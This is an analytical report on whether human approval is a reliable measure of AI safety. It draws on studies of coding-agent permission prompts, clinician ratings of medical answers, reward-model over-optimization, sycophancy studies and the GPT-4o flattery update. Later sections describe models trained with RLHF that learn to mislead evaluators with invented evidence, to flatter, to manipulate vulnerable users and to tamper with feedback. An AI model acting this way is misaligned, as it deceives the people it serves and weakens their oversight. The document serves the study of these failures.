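Rane also discusses several objections to the standard. It could discourage useful behavior that no person would have thought of, such as an unusual move in Go. Rane would therefore apply it mainly to systems that deal with people or make decisions about them. Ideas of what is reasonable also change. For example, people once considered it unreasonable for women to be lawyers. Rane answers that the public must be able to understand and challenge an AI system's decisions, as people can challenge a court ruling.

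What counts as reasonable also varies from place to place. Rane gives the example of an AI system that looks for poachers in drone footage of African national parks. Farmers along the parks' borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory might mistake the farmers for poachers. If the evaluators were also American, they might approve of the alerts without realizing that the system was reporting farmers.

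## Whether approval tracks safety

Even if evaluators all agreed, their approval could be a poor guide to safety. Premise 2 of the argument for comparing systems by prediction error is that people's approval reflects whether the behavior is safe. Two 2026 datasets test this premise by measuring approval and safety separately, one for people approving a coding agent's requests and the other for clinicians choosing between medical answers. In neither case had anyone set up a system to mislead the people judging it. Misleading evaluators is a further problem for systems trained to win approval.

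### Approving a coding agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. It can also present a plan for a whole task for the user to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans.

A predictor that always gave the base rate would have a Brier score of 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03 on the prompts and 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 0.24 on the plans. By raw error, approval of the prompts looks about eight times more predictable. If the prompts and the plans came from different agents, this would count under the proposal as evidence that the first agent was safer. A skill score would remove the difference, because the predictor does no better than the base rate on either set, but it wouldn't show whether users were right to approve.

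Careful users could also approve 97% of prompts, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 1 in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, users who caught all the dangerous ones would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who caught none. To tell careful users from careless ones, an evaluator has to know which commands were dangerous.

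To test whether people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 13.6% of the testers stopped the command. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognizable as dangerous.

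Suppose a predictor had learned from ordinary prompts to expect 97% approval and gave the same forecast for the planted command.

| Testers' response to the planted command | Share who approve | Brier score of the 97% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone had stopped it | 0% | 0.94 |
| Early in a session | 83% | 0.16 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 95% | 0.05 |

If everyone had stopped the command, an evaluator would have seen a large prediction error and known that something unusual had happened. Instead, approval stayed predictable when it should have changed, and became more predictable as the testers became less attentive. Approval was also weak evidence that a command was safe. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous, and people approve 97% of all commands and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, about 1 in 1,100 approved commands is still dangerous.

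This could distort a comparison between two agents. Suppose both propose dangerous commands equally often, but one asks for permission 5 times per session and the other 60 times. If the second agent's users start approving out of habit, that agent will have a higher approval rate and a lower prediction error, even though its users are less likely to stop a dangerous command.

Anthropic reported the experiment when introducing its own automated check, which the results favor. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the planted command at random. People who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them, which could explain part of the decline. Willison (2026), an independent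 software developer, accepted that people tire of confirming requests, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Habit and missing information

Developers' accounts support the idea that approval becomes habitual. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The testers' behavior suggests that intending to be careful may not be enough, though the two studies involved different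 people.

High approval rates may come partly from habit, but users also often can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script, so even a user who reads the whole prompt carefully could miss the danger.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes contain more information than any other approval requests, while most prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command. Plans therefore give users more to judge, which may help explain why users reject them so much more often.

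But users may reject a plan for reasons other than safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about when they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users probably reject many plans because they want something else, so a higher rejection rate doesn't prove better safety checking.

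People stop some unwanted actions when the prompts are clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and approved 94.1% of those the task required.

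That is far more than the 13.6% of testers who stopped the dangerous command. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of them were for unwanted actions. The seven unwanted actions varied in how objectionable they were. Participants approved 88.2% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, but 20.6% of requests to post publicly that the user was traveling. Approving an unrequested phone call may be a reasonable choice rather than a lapse of attention.

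People's sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were protected. Yan had another group set standing rules for the assistant before the day began. Most of these rules required it to ask first, and participants then often approved what it asked for. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior than the group asked to approve each action, but felt about as much in control. Nobody's real money or data was at risk, so people might behave differently with their own accounts.

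### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

Clinicians comparing medical answers have more to read than a one-line command, and they are trained to recognize dangerous advice. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. In each comparison, a clinician chose the better of two answers without knowing which language models had written them.

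The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. Elhassan and colleagues counted a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure. They turned the choices into a preference score for each model using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures |
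|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

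The most preferred model has the highest failure rate, 18.0%. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Elhassan and colleagues contrast with it as "a more conservative model", has a rate of 7.2%. The rates of the two least preferred models are almost as far apart, at 6.8% and 15.7%. A model's preference rank would therefore help very little in guessing its failure rate.

One of the paper's figures gives a much stronger correlation between preference and harmlessness failures, −0.61, and a rank correlation of −0.64. If correct, these values would mean that preferred models fail less often, which would support premise 2 and contradict the paper's title. Recalculating from the twelve rows of the table gives about −0.06 for both. The table omits one of the paper's 13 models, but no single model could account for the difference. Even the most extreme thirteenth model would move the rank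 correlation only to about −0.26.

Across twelve models, the correlation between preference and safety is −0.06, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.5. That is too few models to show whether the two are related.

The models also answered different mixes of cases. Specialists chose models relevant to their own work, and only some models handled images. Clinicians marked 89.9% of the answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as failures on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. A model that fails on 10% of text cases and 50% of image cases would have an overall failure rate of 14% if a tenth of its cases had images and 30% if half did. For this reason, Elhassan and colleagues warn against using their table as a safety ranking.

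Another reason for caution about the failure rates is that the paper reports harmlessness failures of 22% on shorter cases and 37% on longer ones, although none of the twelve models in the table exceeds 18.0%. These numbers are consistent only if a thirteenth model had a very high failure rate and a large share of the ratings.

### When the same clinician judges both answers

Individual comparisons avoid the problem of unequal case mixes, because both answers respond to the same case. Elhassan and colleagues had full ratings for 5,168 comparisons. In each, the same clinician chose an answer and rated both. The next table shows how the preferred answer's ratings compared with the other's.

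| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the preferred answer was no safer in 46.0% of comparisons, but in nearly all of these, clinicians rated the two answers equally harmless. When their harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians preferred the safer answer 93% of the time. This supports premise 2 much more strongly than the paper's title suggests.

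The 93% may be too high, though, because a clinician who liked one answer overall may have rated it higher on everything, including harmlessness. Having one clinician choose and another rate the answers would show how much of the agreement comes from this.

Ties are a more basic problem. When two answers are rated equally, one still wins, and the preference doesn't show whether both are safe or both are dangerous. A system could therefore win most of its comparisons while giving dangerous advice, as long as the other systems' advice was no better. Asking whether each answer is acceptable would avoid this.

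Elhassan and colleagues also examined which features of the answers explained the clinicians' choices. They used McFadden's pseudo-R², a skill score based on log loss instead of the Brier score. A value of 0 means no improvement over predicting 50% for each answer, which has a log loss of 0.69.

| Features used to explain the choice | Pseudo-R² | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 0.29 |
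| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 0.31 |
| Refusing, or referring the patient for further care | 0.0002 | 0.69 |
| All of them | 0.731 | 0.19 |

The surface features explained preference slightly better than the safety ratings did, so a predictor could forecast clinicians' choices fairly well without any information about safety. If it did better on one system than on another, that might only be because the first system's answers varied more obviously in length or clarity.

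The two groups of features overlap a great deal, since their separate pseudo-R² values add up to far more than the 0.731 for all features together. Adding the other features to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by 0.14, nearly all of it from the safety ratings. Adding the other features to the safety ratings raises it by 0.18. Clinicians' choices therefore seem to reflect both surface features and safety.

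In medicine, the completeness of an answer also affects its safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that over 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' medical recommendations were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. When clinicians prefer a more complete answer, that answer may therefore also be safer.

*MedArena* (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions. When explaining their choices, the clinicians cited depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy. But the ranking of the models stayed stable after the researchers controlled for length and formatting, which suggests that these don't decide which models clinicians prefer.

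### Asking about harm directly

One response to these results is to ask people specifically about harm instead of asking which answer they like. *First, do NOHARM* takes this approach. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues based 100 cases on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each option on a nine-point scale, according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how serious the harm would be. This produced 12,747 ratings.

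Rating actions is expensive, but researchers can reuse the ratings to score new systems because they aren't tied to particular answers. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Preferences between pairs of answers would not have revealed these rates.

Specific questions also seem to produce more agreement. The three ratings of an action fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. But Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues note that the ratings are subjective and come mostly from specialists at academic medical centers. The ratings measure the harm an action could cause, not what happened to any patient. If the whole panel shared a mistaken belief about a treatment, the ratings would reflect it.

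Elhassan and colleagues propose an easier correction that keeps the preferences. Whenever a clinician preferred an answer but rated it as less harmless or less accurate than the other one, they reversed the preference. They then recalculated the ranking, which changed the order of the models considerably. However, the correction affects at most about 6% of the comparisons with full ratings, and it doesn't address ties between two dangerous answers.

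A coding agent could similarly ask users whether a command might delete something they can't restore, as well as asking for permission. Answering would take longer, and asking at every prompt could tire people even faster. An evaluator could reduce this burden by asking about a random sample of commands, or by having reviewers answer later from a record of the session. Reviewing later gives people more time, but it can't prevent harm during the session.

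Asking about harm also means that the error would measure how well the predictor anticipates judgments of harm, which is closer to the purpose of a safety comparison.

### Informed and attentive evaluators

Training evaluators helps only if they use what they know. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem or concern. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risks didn't guarantee close review, though the result doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

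Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some of the agent's actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant. All of these figures are self-reported, so the true rates may be higher.

Medical studies, in which researchers can plant errors, show similar limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free suggestions. The course didn't fully protect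 physicians from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

Experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

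Shorter sessions would reduce fatigue, but that probably wouldn't be enough, because about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Giving evaluators something concrete to check may work better. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands and reading sensitive files. However, the developers who inspected diffs may already have been more careful than the others.

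Expert evaluators are expensive, and their approval may be weak evidence of how safe a system is with its ordinary users. For example, a panel of rested specialists might stop 90% of an agent's dangerous commands, while the agent's actual users might stop 14%. A safety comparison needs the panel's verdicts to identify which commands are dangerous and the users' verdicts to estimate how many get through.

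### Planting known dangers

An evaluator can plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, to measure how often people notice danger and judge how far to trust their approval. Without that measurement, the same number of rejections could mean very different levels of danger. Suppose an agent's users stop 30 dangerous commands in a month. If they catch 13.6% of such commands, as the testers did, the agent proposed about 220, and about 190 got through. If they catch 59.6%, the average for the unwanted actions in Yan's experiment, it proposed about 50, and about 20 got through.

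These estimates assume that real dangers are as easy to notice as the planted ones. Yan's participants stopped between 12% and 79% of the unwanted actions, depending on the action, so an evaluator who plants only obvious dangers will overestimate how well people protect themselves against subtle ones. Planting several kinds of danger and reporting each separately would show the difference, but it requires more participants. The 95% interval around 13.6% is about ±2 percentage points with 1,053 testers, and would be about ±7 with 100 testers for each kind of danger.

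The method also needs some deception and a safe way to carry it out. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. In a company's daily work, planted requests would interrupt people and could make them suspicious of legitimate ones. Users who learned to expect planted requests might also be more attentive during a test than usual.

To compare two agents, an evaluator should plant the same commands in both agents' sessions after each agent has done the same amount of work. If one agent asks for permission so often that its users stop reading the prompts, that is a safety problem with the agent, and planting the commands after the same number of prompts would hide it.

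Planted requests can only test dangers that the evaluator has already thought of, and they don't measure the agent's own behavior. Catching every planted command shows that users are attentive to that kind of command, but not how often the agent would propose something equally dangerous in a form that nobody recognizes.

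## Systems trained to win approval

Developers train assistants to produce answers that a predictor of approval scores highly, but an answer can score highly without being any better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The predictor, called a reward model, learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores the assistant's new ones. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. As training continues, the assistant's answers drift away from those that people compared, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers it has rarely seen.

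*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the outputs of the system trained with it. For example, if people mostly preferred the longer answer in the original comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the system then learns to pad its answers.

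The change in prediction error depends on how people react to the new answers. Suppose the reward model is also the approval predictor, and half of the assistant's answers are correct throughout.

| Stage | Predicted approval | Actual approval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| After training, people reject many of the new answers | 97% | 60% | 0.38 |
| After training, the new answers win people over | 97% | 97% | 0.03 |

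If people dislike the padding, the error more than doubles, so the evaluator can tell that something is wrong. If people find the new answers persuasive, the error falls by four-fifths, and the assistant looks more predictable even though it is correct no more often than before.

### Over-optimization

A reward model can be accurate on average and still cause training to produce a bad assistant. Suppose an untrained assistant gives one particular bad answer once in 10,000 times, and people never approve of it. The reward model predicts 100% approval for that answer and 80% for every other answer, which is correct for the others. Its Brier score on the untrained assistant's answers is 0.1601, compared with 0.1600 for a predictor without the flaw, too small a difference for any realistic test to detect. But if training maximizes predicted approval, the assistant will always give the bad answer,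 people will always reject it, and the reward model's Brier score will rise to 1.

This happens only if the original assistant sometimes gives the bad answer and the optimization is strong enough to find it. If an operator draws 100 answers and shows users the one with the highest score, users will see the bad answer about 1% of the time. With 10,000 draws, they will see it 63% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original system, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions of answers. In this example, if training maximizes predicted approval minus λ times the divergence, the bad answer makes up more than half of the output once λ is below about 0.022.

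In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against these using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

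With both methods, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α reflects how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends downward. Their values differ between methods. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

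Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although this result may depend on the training settings.

In this experiment, an evaluator comparing the small reward model's forecasts with the gold model's judgments would have seen a growing gap. The gap widens even while training is still improving the answers, because optimization favors answers that the reward model overrates. A rising prediction error is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system has become worse.

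*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that is inaccurate but harmless. It overrates every answer by the same amount, so it still ranks them correctly, and choosing the answers it scores highest can't make the answers worse. An approval predictor with the same flaw would have a worse Brier score but the same AUROC, so if the Brier score gets worse after training, the evaluator should check whether the predictions are still in the right order.

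Later studies found over-optimization in other training methods and looked at what limits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a system directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained system's answers. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimization.

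Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

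where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original system can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are better. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. That quantity rises by only 40% when the amount of data grows 500-fold, so collecting more comparisons is a slow remedy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

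Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings to forecast the gain from optimizing against a reward model. Their forecast is A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence, A measures how closely the reward model's scores follow human ratings overall, and B is a correction that depends largely on how people rate the answers with extreme scores. Two reward models can agree with people equally well on average and still have different values of B, so average agreement isn't enough to predict the effect of optimizing against them.

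On items held out from the calibration, this forecast had a lower error than one based on A alone. But Choi and colleagues checked it only up to K = 0.10 and made no forecast for strong optimization. Even picking the better of two answers has a divergence of 0.19, by the formula Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling.

### When the wrong answers become convincing

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's scores were correct by definition, so no answer could score higher than it deserved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second kind of over-optimization, in which people approve of something they don't want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

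In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could have this effect on language models. They used two tasks with known answers, which were questions about long passages and programming problems. For the questions, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded another model of the same size if its program passed the two simplest tests.

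Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
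|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing.

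These evaluators were making an effort, unlike the users who approve commands out of habit. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet the evaluators' tests found errors only in the original model's program. On the questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence, including made-up statistics.

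The programming reward also predicted approval fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between evaluators' judgments and actual correctness. But it still wasn't a safe target for training. Training on correctness instead misled evaluators far less often and did improve the answers.

Prediction error would have been a confusing signal here. Suppose a predictor knew how often people accepted each model's wrong answers, but couldn't tell which ones they would accept. On the questions, its Brier score for wrong answers would have fallen from 0.24 to 0.23 with the first reward model and from 0.25 to 0.21 with the second. On the programs, it would have risen from 0.21 to 0.25. The evaluators became easier to fool in all three cases, but the score would have moved in different directions because it depends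 only on how close the acceptance rate is to 50%.

These results show that training can lead a model to mislead people without a developer intending it, but they come from small models, two tasks and evaluators with little time, so they don't establish how often this happens today. A detection method based on a model's internal activations had worked well on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, it did little better than guessing.

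### Flattery

A system can also win approval by agreeing with its users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions: one put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two flattered the user to different degrees. All four were about equally accurate on neutral questions, at 53% to 54%. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, the mildly flattering one 44.7% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

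In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one. Satisfaction was also lowest for the accurate version. Approval ratings for the ordinary version and the two flattering ones didn't differ significantly, so they couldn't distinguish a system that held on to the truth 59.6% of the time from one that did so 8.7% of the time.

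The instructions changed both tone and disagreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version more for its tone than for its disagreement. They also never rated the factual answers, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer false ones.

Flattery can affect what people are willing to do as well as how they rate an assistant. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those whose assistant flattered them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose assistant didn't. The flattered group also rated the assistant's answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A later version, published in *Science* under the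 same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and again found that flattery made people less willing to repair conflicts.

People don't always choose flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabeled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

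Training can also produce a system that treats only some users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

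If a system manipulates only a small share of users, the average score over all users hardly changes. Suppose a predictor gives every answer a 90% chance of approval and users do approve of 90% of them, so its Brier score is 0.09. If the system then manipulates 2% of users into approving of everything, the score falls to 0.088, which would look like a tiny improvement because lower Brier scores are better.

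### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says the user ratings likely contributed, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

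The checks before release mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results from users rather than the experts' impressions.

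OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model's behavior wasn't meeting its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published no approval forecasts, so nobody can calculate a prediction error for the update. But the trial users liked the model, and a predictor trained on their ratings would have forecast high approval. A low error on those ratings would have supported the release. OpenAI also watched user feedback, among other signals, before withdrawing the update, but it doesn't say in its account how much that feedback had changed or whether it was decisive.

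OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests look good. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

### Keeping predictors and evaluators out of training

The simplest safeguard is to compare systems using a predictor and evaluators that played no part in training either system. If a developer trained system A against a reward model and then used the same reward model to compare A with B, A's answers would be concentrated among those the reward model tends to score too highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, because a high reward-model score isn't enough.

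A separate predictor helps less if it learned from the same data. Two reward models trained on the same votes may both overrate long answers, so their agreement doesn't show that people will agree with them. New human judgments would reveal this mistake if people dislike the long answers.

Held-out evaluators can still share the weaknesses of the people whose judgments went into training. In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained models' answers misled evaluators who had supplied none of the judgments behind the reward models. Using separate evaluators mainly protects against flaws peculiar to one reward model or one group of people.

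Developers can also bias a held-out panel's results without training on the panel directly. If a company tests 20 versions of an assistant on the same panel and releases the one with the highest approval, it has done the same kind of selection as best-of-n sampling with n = 20. A new panel should judge the chosen version.

Retraining the reward model on new human feedback offers some protection during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final score. By this formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time. New feedback from people the system has already won over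 may reinforce the problem.

### Letting evaluators check facts or see consequences

Evaluators can judge more accurately if they have time to check an answer. The questions in Wen and colleagues' study had reference answers from three to five people who worked without a time limit. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests, while evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones. Thorough checking is slow and expensive, and it works best when an answer is clearly right or wrong, so it would be harder to apply to advice about a friendship.

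*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen some of an action's consequences, so someone might rate travel advice after the trip instead of when they first read it. The paper proves that, as evaluators see consequences further into the future, their feedback can come as close as desired to that of someone who sees all the consequences. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the larger an option's advantage, the more likely evaluators are to pick it. Waiting doesn't help with consequences that stay hidden, such as a security flaw that nobody discovers.

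Time alone isn't enough to stop people from favoring a flattering assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. People rated the flattering assistant as more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had used the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

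This is a reason to doubt that long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to emphasize, will reliably penalize flattery. The study doesn't test the proposal in *RLHS*, though, because participants rated each new conversation and didn't judge old advice by its results.

### Decoupled approval

A system may also be able to interfere with the feedback itself, for example by putting users in a generous mood or changing the recorded ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method for this problem, building on Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training uses only that feedback.

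Suppose an assistant can either do something useful, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the user, which deserves 0 but makes the user add 10 points to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training, flattery gets a rating of 10 and useful work gets 1, so the assistant learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, the user rates an action chosen independently of the one the assistant took. Both actions then get the same average bonus, so useful work averages one point more than flattery however often the assistant flatters. If it flatters half the time, for example, the average bonus is 5 points, so useful work gets an average rating of 6 and flattery gets 5.

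Let δ(k) be the rating that action k deserves and c the distortion caused by the action taken. Because the system chooses the action to be rated independently of the action it takes, the average rating of k is δ(k) + E[c], where E[c] is the same for every k. The method therefore depends on each action distorting all ratings by the same amount.

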